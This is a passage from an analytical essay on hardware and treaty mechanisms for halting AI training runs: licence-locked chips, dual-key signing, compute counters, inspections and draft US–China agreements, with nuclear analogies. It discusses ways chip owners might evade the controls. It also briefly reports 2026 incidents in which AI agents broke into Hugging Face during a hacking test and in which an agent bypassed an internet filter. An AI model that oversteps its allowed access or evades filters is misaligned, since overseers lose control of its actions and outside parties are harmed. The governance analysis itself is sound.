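The random challenge keeps an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that even after five years of licensing a million chips, a new challenge would have about one chance in 10^25 of matching an earlier one. The block also holds no secret for a thief to extract, because its public key can't be used to make licences.

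The design adds few transistors to a chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The design work would be a bigger burden, because engineers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout, and a faulty block could stop a chip that had a valid licence.

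Because the allowance counts operations, a "seven-day licence" permits seven days' work at full speed, and a chip running at half speed could run for fourteen. It would do no more computing in total, but it could still be running after the date when inspectors expected it to stop. As Petrie describes it, an owner could also ask for several licences in a row and build up a reserve, so the issuer would have to keep count. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents already in use, addresses these problems with licences that carry both a budget and an expiry date, and the chip enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed.

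### From one signature to two

Petrie's paper leaves open who should sign, and it recommends a quorum mainly to protect against theft of the key. But requiring two signatures would also turn his off switch into a dual-key system.

The chip could hold a public key for each government and require signatures from both. Alternatively, the governments could split a single private key, using a technique that lets them sign together without either ever having the whole key. The chip would then check one ordinary signature and need no extra circuits. Separate keys seem better between rivals, because a government could examine a chip and confirm that its own signature was necessary. With a split key, it would have to trust that nobody had kept a complete copy when the key was made. The drawback of separate keys is that Petrie's public keys are part of the wiring, so the governments could not replace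 a stolen key or admit a new keyholder without making new chips.

Under either version, the chips need each government's consent to run, because any government can stop them by withholding its signature. But each block needs its own licence, so a data centre with 100,000 chips of 10,000 blocks each would need a billion signatures from each keyholder at every renewal. Officials could not examine them one by one, so each government would have a machine sign them in bulk, which could weaken the consent requirement.

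If a government's signing machine signed every request until somebody told it to stop, a government that did nothing would be approving the run, which the expiring licence was meant to prevent. This would resemble the missile codes that the Air Force reportedly set to eight zeros, which left the lock in place but restrained nobody. A treaty could avoid this by requiring a named official to release each batch of signatures.

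The exchange of challenges raises a security problem too. Petrie estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that this may worry operators who keep their data centres offline to prevent leaks. Under a dual key, a rival government would receive that data, and a message is easy to hide in random numbers.

### How long a licence should last

A short licence lets a keyholder stop a run quickly, but it gives both keyholders more chances to stop one by mistake. A government that decided to halt a run just after signing a seven-day licence would wait seven days for the chips to stop. With daily licences, it would wait one day.

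Suppose a run lasts 90 days and each of two governments wrongly refuses to sign 1% of licences (an invented figure) because of a clerical error, technical fault or false alarm. If licences are weekly, the run needs 13, including the first, and therefore 26 signatures. The chance of getting all 26 is 0.99 to the power of 26, or about 77%, which leaves about a 23% chance that a mistake halts the run. Daily licences need 180 signatures, which raises that chance to about 84%. The last column of the table shows the results for an error rate one-tenth as high.

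| Licence length | Longest wait for a halt | Signatures needed in 90 days | Chance of a mistaken halt, 1% wrong refusals | Chance of a mistaken halt, 0.1% wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 180 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 days | 3 days | 60 | 45% | 6% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 26 | 23% | 3% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 6 | 6% | 0.6% |

Signing each weekly licence two days before the old one ran out would give the governments two days to correct a mistake before any chip stopped. If they corrected nine mistakes in ten, the chance of a mistake stopping a run with weekly licences would fall from 23% to about 3%, but the longest wait for a halt would grow from seven days to nine. Adding keyholders would help more. If any three of five signatures were enough, mistakes would stop a run with daily licences less than once in a thousand runs, provided the keyholders' mistakes were independent.

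The calculation assumes that each signature has its own chance of a mistake, which is reasonable for clerical errors but not for a quarrel between governments. If one government refused to sign anything for a month, weekly licences would stop the run almost as surely as daily ones.

Petrie suggests that licences should last for days so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection or carry the challenges and licences by hand. But his blocks also lose their allowance whenever the chip loses power, so a power cut would force the owner to ask both governments for new licences, even if the old ones had not expired.

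The owner could restart a mistakenly halted run from saved weights, but a lock that slowed the chips instead of stopping them would be less abrupt. Ansari describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. At that rate, the work of a 90-day run would take almost 25 years, but the owner could still save files and diagnose faults.

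Seven days is too long to wait if a model is already doing something dangerous. Someone at the data centre would have to cut the power, and the licences would only keep the owner from starting again.

### Telling a training run from other work

Petrie's blocks stop all computing, including any existing models the chips are running for customers. A rule about training needs a lock that can detect a large training run. Petrie mentions licences for particular workloads only as future work, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which he wrote with Aarne, describes a way to measure a run as it grows.

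A small security processor beside each chip would count the chip's operations, starting from zero after a restart that clears the memory. Whenever a chip sent data to another, it would attach a list of every chip that had contributed and how many operations each had done. The receiving processor would merge this list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip. The total would be the number of operations that could have influenced the result, and the processor could halt the run when the total reached the limit.

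Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends the answer back. With a single running total, the second chip would return a count of 3,000, and the first would add its own 2,000 again and report 5,000. A list of separate counts gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

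An owner might try to evade the limit by stopping a run below it and feeding the partly trained model into a "new" run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the processor could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had vouched for it or had seen it months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, an owner would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

The method depends on an accurate count of operations from every chip. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Counters that could resist tampering by a chip's owner still need research.

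### Changing the rules in chips already in use

Governments may need to lower a limit on training as algorithms improve, so they would want to update the rules in chips that companies already own. Phones and computers usually accept a software update only if the manufacturer has signed it. *Technical Options* replaces the manufacturer with a group, any *k* of whose *n* members can approve a change:

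1. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the new rules.
2. It goes through the signatures that came with them and ignores any from people who are not on its list of signers, as well as second signatures from the same signer.
3. It checks each remaining signature against the fingerprint and that signer's public key.
4. It installs the rules once it has found *k* valid signatures, and otherwise keeps the old ones.

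A small adjustment within an agreed range might need signatures from a bare majority, while replacing the whole system might need a larger majority.

An update could also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required. This would let the group replace a lost key or add a member, but it is dangerous for a minority. If three of five governments could change the list by themselves, they could remove the other two, and the chips would accept the change. A keyholder would be wise to insist that any change to the list need every signature, even if ordinary changes do not.

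### Compared with a nuclear lock

A nuclear lock has to hold on every weapon because a single stolen bomb could destroy a city, but a chip lock could fail on hundreds of chips and still do its job. Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, since large training runs need that many. Defeating one block also gains an attacker nothing, because the other blocks would still spoil the results. He argues that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

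The advantage shrinks if all the blocks share a flaw, so Petrie recommends putting several independently designed types of block on each chip. He also worries about physical tampering, weaknesses in the cryptography and sabotage during manufacture. A chip's owner also has far more time to break the lock than a rebel officer with a stolen bomb, because the owner can legally keep the chips in a private building for years and practise on spares.

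Petrie mainly considers the threat from a secret private project with about a billion dollars. He treats a government that openly tries to unlock its chips as a harder case, but a treaty between governments has to plan for that case. Ansari thinks no lock could be completely secure against a state. The review suggests aiming for evidence of tampering, as international nuclear inspectors do. That seems realistic, but it would change the second key's purpose. A government that learned of tampering could protest or retaliate, but the training run might finish first.

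Losing the codes would be worse for chips than for bombs. General Lemnitzer feared in 1962 that troops cut off from headquarters would be unable to use their weapons. If a government lost the private key for Petrie's chips, the chips would stop working permanently, because the public key in their wiring can't be changed. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using a different key for each batch of chips, although each additional backup increases the risk of theft.

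Requiring two keys protects against theft but makes loss more likely. If each government had a 1% chance of losing its key and a 1% chance of having it stolen, the chance of both keys being stolen would be 0.01%, while the chance of losing at least one would be about 2%. If any two of three keys were enough, the chance of losing too many would fall to about 0.03%, but the chance of a thief getting enough would rise to about the same figure, and two governments could train without the third.

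Nuclear locks and AI chip locks differ most in who makes them. The United States built its own locks for its own weapons, and when it offered the technology to Moscow in 1971, the Soviet Union could refuse and keep watching its weapons in its own way. A foreign keyholder to AI chips would have to rely on a lock that someone else designed and made. Nvidia is American, and according to Ansari, a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States dominated the production of advanced chips as of 2023. A hidden weakness could let the maker's government train without permission or switch off its rival's chips at will.

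Petrie would let outsiders audit the design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits. If 1% of the chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip 95% of the time. Inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. *Technical Options* also suggests fitting three security processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result, so that no single maker could defeat the lock.

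### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built a shared lock for AI training. Ansari found no prototype of one and rated several related controls by how close they were to use in April 2026:

| Control | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company cuts off a customer | Usable now | The customer can move abroad or buy its own chips |
| Inspectors visit data centres | Usable now | Visits take many people and cannot be continuous |
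| Servers locate a chip by timing its replies | Near term, using software | Someone might build equipment to fake the location |
| The chip counts its own operations | Needs research and development | Today's counters are easy to reach |
| An off switch inside the chip | Needs research and development | New chips take years to design and to replace old ones |
| Several parties must sign before a run starts | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed way to handle a signer who doesn't answer |

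*WADJET* (2026) describes the closest recent prototype, though it has a different purpose. It is a gate that decides which jobs may reach a small accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The gate decrypts and checks each job, and the processor has no other route to the accelerator. An off switch would also need to guard every route, since an owner who found an unguarded one could ignore the licence. But the gate protects one modest accelerator on a development board. It also uses a cipher with a shared secret key, so a thief who extracted the key could approve jobs. Petrie's public keys are meant to prevent this.

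Existing AI chips don't contain Petrie's blocks, and owners cannot add them. *Technical Options* estimates that a manufacturer would need one to four years to put security hardware into its designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the older ones obsolete for frontier training. That is 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, so if a manufacturer started in early 2027, the older chips would become obsolete for frontier training between late 2030 and the end of 2034. In the meantime, the unlocked chips would still work.

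Manufacturers could add a weaker lock sooner by changing a chip's firmware, its low-level code, so that it needed regular authorisation. The H100 already checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, though a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might defeat that check. The manufacturer would also have to cooperate.

Nvidia has publicly refused to build kill switches into its chips, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they would help hackers and create a single point of failure. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The warning about a single point of failure is a good one, because even with thousands of blocks, the same keys would control every chip in a batch. The argument is weaker against a lock with a public design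 and keys held by more than one government, since much of the essay is about secret backdoors.

Nvidia has moved further on tracking chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the proposed US Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence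 tool, which verifies the location of chips and already covers more than 100,000 of them.

The Chip Security Act would make manufacturers track advanced chips and report any they suspected had reached prohibited users. Several lawmakers wanted to attach such proposals to the annual military bill (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report). The Act would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify the licence before connecting (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)).

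Foster's bill resembles a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would not run without valid authorisation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports the think tank's view that versions of the technology exist but need to be made more secure, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in every advanced chip. If only American officials could authorise the chips, the arrangement would resemble the one for American bombs in Europe, where one government holds all the codes. Ansari thinks many states would find that unacceptable, and that schemes for sharing the power to disable chips are still only concepts.

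### Locking the building instead

Governments could control data centres without waiting for new chips. Cloud companies already suspend customers who break their rules, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this ability to cap a customer's computing until it met certain conditions, such as an audit of its model. They think regulators should set the conditions because cloud companies earn money by granting access. Two governments could agree that a provider needs permission from both before it lets a customer exceed a cap. This would work as a dual key only while the provider obeyed, and it would not cover developers that own their chips.

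Inspectors could monitor those developers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of research, but physical access could often replace them. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, install cameras and make sure that no chips were removed.

Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data at full speed with each other but have only a slow link to the rest of the building. The link would be fast enough to send a model's answers to users but too slow for the constant exchange of partial results in a large training run. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment if inspectors had access to the site. Ansari is more doubtful about limiting connections,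 because developers are learning to train with less communication and have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, so the limits would probably still slow the largest runs, at least for a few years.

A timer could also cut a data centre's power unless officials from both governments reset it every week. This would give the same protection as a weekly licence, without new chips, as long as the officials could stay in the building and guard the wiring. But the host government would control the gate, as the Germans did around the alert aircraft in 1962, and could remove the foreign official and bypass the timer in an afternoon.

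Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose combining chip locks with a worldwide register of chips and legal limits on their production and export. They concede that the hardware is not ready. The register seems the most urgent of the three parts, because inspectors can put a timer or a slow link only on chips they know about.

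## Who would hold the keys to an AI halt

A chip lock, a power timer or a register of chips is useless unless someone has the authority to act on it. Proposals for an international halt to AI training differ on who should have that authority, and some leave the question open.

### The draft agreement between America and China

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 comes closest to a dual key. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. Either could also veto a decision by the technical body that ran the agreement from day to day. Other countries could join the treaty, and the Council could invite some to its debates, but they could vote only if it admitted them as members.

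The dual-key arrangement is clearest for medium-sized training runs, between the draft's limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft bans anything larger, with exemptions for uses such as medical technology. For a medium-sized run, the developer would have to show its code, data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors inside the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. A company in Texas would need a Chinese official's signature, much as a British Thor crew needed an American officer's key.

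Once the training run has started, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. But either government can veto the body's decisions, so the one whose company is training the model could presumably cancel the order. The draft does not settle whether the pause would stay in force while the two governments argued.

The same problem affects the draft's other ways of stopping a run. The Council could use a remote switch to disable chips when it could not verify what they were doing, but it would need China's agreement to disable Chinese chips. Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites would also need both members' approval, and the country under inspection could reject individual inspectors. So the draft gives each power a firm veto over starting a medium-sized run, but halting one already under way would require something close to the other power's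 consent.

As a last resort, the draft would let any member state act without joint consent if it had credible evidence that another country was breaking the rules to build superintelligence. The state could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. It would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. The Council would review the action afterwards, but an attacker that was one of its two members could probably block a finding against itself.

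### Other proposals

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", in which chips would need licences from a central authority. They say this authority could be a national regulator or a treaty body. That choice decides who holds the keys, because if a national regulator licensed the chips on its own territory, foreign governments would have no key.

They also suggest that a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could set the rules for chip exports, and that the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could agree on production quotas. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so it would have a say over exports only in the United Nations version. One of their ideas does resemble a dual key. The chips would encrypt a trained model, and several parties would have to approve its release. But they concede that this would not stop the developer from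 misusing the model internally.

Barnett and colleagues mostly write of "authorities" without saying whose. They see no technical obstacle to those authorities tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting chips at the level of the data centre, but say that controls built into the chips lack even working prototypes. One of the plans for a halt that they compare, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes that states deter each other's dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them. Each rival could then stop the other without inspectors or a treaty, but a government whose data centre had just failed might not know whether the sabotage was limited or the start of a wider attack.

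Another plan would stop the production of new AI chips. Rivals could check the halt from satellite images and electricity use, because chip factories are few, large and fragile. The plan would not switch off chips already in use, but Barnett and colleagues think it could delay dangerous AI by decades.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) leaves the decision to halt a training run with national regulators. Companies would first notify their government of the largest runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need permission. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would set standards, monitor compliance and promote AI, but it would not stop runs itself. A Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on governments by barring countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips.

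Belfield also describes a joint AI project run by the United States and its allies, with a membership similar to NATO's. Agreements with adversaries come last in his plan for the project.

### The companies' own halts in 2026

In the best-known halts of 2026, companies chose to pause their own work. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Its rival Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments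 for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that slipped past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

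These pauses show that a developer can stop its own training quickly. But the same company decided when to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume, and its competitors did not have to join in, which matters to a company that fears falling behind. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead. A shared switch is meant to solve this problem by stopping the competitors too.

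Governments have so far only talked. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). This is consultation, the weakest of the arrangements Britain had over American weapons. But it matches the early stages of the path Scher and colleagues sketch, in which the two governments open secure channels and give notice of large runs before they negotiate limits.

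Four days later, Trump and six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Neither government seems ready to accept a foreign veto. That September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News).

| Arrangement | Who can prevent a run from starting | Who can stop a run already under way |
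|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, medium-sized runs | American or Chinese inspectors | The technical body, unless either government vetoes the order |
| Pause button of Al Ramiah and colleagues | Whoever issues the chip licences | The same body, by refusing to renew them |
| Belfield's regulation and agency | The national regulator | The national regulator |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Any state able to sabotage the project | Any state able to sabotage the project |
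| Company pauses of 2026 | The company | The company |

### Rivals holding each other's keys

Britain and the United States shared an enemy, so refusing to fire the Thor missiles in a war would have weakened Britain's own defence. That gave Britain a strong reason not to refuse lightly. A Chinese inspector who refused to approve an American training run would be holding back a competitor, and the refusal would do China little harm unless America retaliated.

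The rival would also learn some of the developer's secrets. The Americans could hide the workings of their bombs from the Germans because the Germans did not need to understand a bomb to refuse to fly it. An inspector, however, has to know what is in a training run to judge it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from carrying away data or storage devices, but an expert who had read a rival's training code would remember some of it.

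Arms control between enemies is probably a closer precedent than nuclear sharing. The United States and the Soviet Union banned most of their medium-range missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, without either side giving the other a key to its weapons. For thirteen years inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles large enough to carry a missile, though they could not go inside the factories. The treaty had no expiry date, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and in 2025 Russia said it would stop observing the limits.

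### What a supplier could withhold

The United States never had to hand its allies a complete weapon, because it kept the warhead and later also the code. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of new chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods on the main international control list has six to 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore cut off a country that broke the rules from new chips.

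But a Jupiter missile was useless without its warhead, while a data centre that receives no new chips works just as well the next day. Scher and colleagues put the working life of AI chips at a few years and point out that China is developing its own supply chain. Cutting off new chips would therefore limit what a country could train later but do little to stop a training run already under way. Only a chip that needed regular approval, such as one with the expiring licences described earlier, would give the supplier the kind of control Washington has over the bombs in Europe.

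Scher and colleagues mention two stronger measures that they left out of their draft. One is a pair of kill switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's large clusters. This seems dangerous because a government planning to break the agreement would have a strong reason to disable its rival's chips just before doing so, and the rival, knowing this, might act first. An expiring licence works more slowly, which gives both sides some time to talk before the chips stop.

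The other measure would put important AI data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if a party withdrew. The safeguard would be the host's control of the ground, which at Incirlik was a danger to the owner of the bombs. The third country would hold a key of its own, and each power would have to trust it not to side with the other in return for some benefit.

### Inspectors on a host's territory

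Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each site might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach it, and the technical body could make a country merge its sites if there were too many to watch. Two permanent inspectors already work at each commercial nuclear power plant in the United States.

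An American custodian beside an alert aircraft could see whether the bomb was still there, but an inspector can't tell by looking at racks of chips whether they are training a new model or answering users' questions. The draft therefore adds cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to check that the owner described them honestly.

Military and intelligence data centres would be harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access there, because governments would otherwise refuse to sign. A government would also be most likely to hide a forbidden run in those centres. NATO's nuclear sites in 1962 likewise had the weakest safeguards where the danger was greatest.

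A host country that seized an American bomb would have had to steal it from an ally, and would have gained little once the weapons had code locks, whereas a government that broke an AI agreement would only be keeping chips its own companies had bought. The draft agreement requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, to destroy its large clusters and chip-making equipment or transfer them to sites the Council approves. But a country leaving in order to race ahead on AI would be unlikely to comply. North Korea similarly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

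The inspectors would know that somebody had locked them out, so they could still raise the alarm. The alarm would be less useful if the country could finish a dangerous run quickly.

### What an agreement would miss

In most host countries the only nuclear weapons were American, so the dual key covered everything the host could fire. Britain was the exception, because it also had its own bombers and bombs outside the arrangement. An AI agreement would face a larger version of this problem, because any country that signed might have hidden chips, and anyone can copy a model or an algorithm.

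Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep without monitoring, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic. The table extends their arithmetic to larger clusters. The last column uses 10^26 FLOP, the level at which governments had begun to ask for reports on training runs by the time Belfield wrote in 2024.

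| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Could outsiders find them, according to Scher and colleagues? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No need, since the draft allows them | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

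Real clusters would be slower, because chips lose more time exchanging data as their number grows. Even so, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could probably break the draft's ban within weeks. A run a hundred times larger would take it years, giving spies and whistleblowers more time to notice. Hiding therefore looks practical for modest runs but very hard for the largest.

Better algorithms would change these figures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is thought to have cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

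For this reason the draft also restricts research, which nuclear sharing did not require. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a halt would fail without it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden work, and they propose interviews, embedded auditors and asylum for whistleblowers. Governments would still find it much harder to verify what researchers were working on than to count chips. A small group with a new approach to AI might need little equipment.

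The draft also leaves a gap for existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The draft accepts that nobody can stop people from using these models and limits only their further training, to 10^23 FLOP.

Clusters may also become easier to scatter. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which separate groups of chips trained a large model with about a hundredth of the usual communication between them.

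Countries outside the agreement could also catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

### Minutes, days and weeks

A missile attack would have left governments only minutes to consult, but the largest AI training runs would leave much more time. Even at the optimistic speeds in the table, 100,000 chips would need 12 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and Belfield says the most capable systems take months to train. Two governments could meet several times before such a run finished, so a promise to consult would be worth more than it was to a country hosting missiles.

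A low compute limit would leave two governments much less time to consult. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a data centre with 100,000 chips could reach it in about three hours, long before the governments had arranged a meeting. Weekly chip licences would be too loose to enforce that limit, because one week's allowance for that data centre would permit about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 60 times the limit. Either the chips would have to measure the compute used in each run, or inspectors would have to approve each job before it started.

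The draft's dispute procedure is also slow by this standard. Scher and colleagues would give a country accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council then ordered an inspection at once, the country would have another 24 hours to open the site, for a total of six days, or half of the 12-day run in the table. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the five-day deadline may need to be shorter.

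An AI system that is already doing damage leaves even less time. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A second keyholder could not have helped during that week because OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop.

In such an emergency, the person nearest the equipment should be able to cut the power immediately, without asking anybody. Governments could then require joint consent to restart it. Under a similar rule in the draft, an oversized run that a country discovers on its territory must stop immediately and can resume only with the technical body's approval. Letting one person cut the power would lead to more mistaken stops, but the owner could undo most of them.

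### Would either side stay in?

In their third report on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others do, to argue that an agreement covering all AI-relevant chips could be stable. Their result holds only under assumptions about what states want and how likely a catastrophe is. A separate example with invented numbers shows why those assumptions matter.

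Suppose two states have agreed to a halt that removes all risk of catastrophe. If both stay, each gets zero. If either leaves, both start racing to build a more powerful AI, and the race may end in a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000, whoever causes it. If it doesn't, the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100. If they leave at the same time, each is equally likely to win, but a state that leaves first gets a head start.

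If a head start gives the first to leave a 75% chance of winning, its average gain from a race without a catastrophe is 50 (75 minus 25). With a 10% chance of catastrophe, its expected result is −55 (45 minus 100), so it does better to stay, provided it trusts its rival to stay too.

If a state expects its rival to leave, it would rather leave at the same time, because it then loses 100 on average, compared with 145 if it is left behind. The last column of the table shows how sure of its rival a state has to be.

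| Chance that the first to leave wins | Smallest risk of catastrophe that makes staying better, if the rival will certainly stay | Largest chance of the rival leaving at which staying is still better, if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 82% |
| 75% | 5% | 55% |
| 90% | 7% | 28% |

Hidden chips and slow inspections give a state that breaks the halt a larger head start. Good inspections catch cheats and, by shrinking that head start, make each side less afraid of being left behind. If the head start is small, a state could be fairly suspicious of its rival and still prefer to stay in the halt.

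Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments agree to a halt. In the example, a 10% risk keeps both states in the agreement only if they trust each other enough or the head start is small. The example also generously assumes that both states see the same risk, lose nothing by halting, and start the race level. In reality, the country with the better chips and models would expect to win more often, so it would have more reason to leave, and each government would give up some of the benefits of better AI for as long as it stayed.

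The assumption about shared beliefs is probably the weakest. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would leave in every row of the table, however good the inspections were and however much it trusted its rival. Sanctions or the threat of force might still keep it in.
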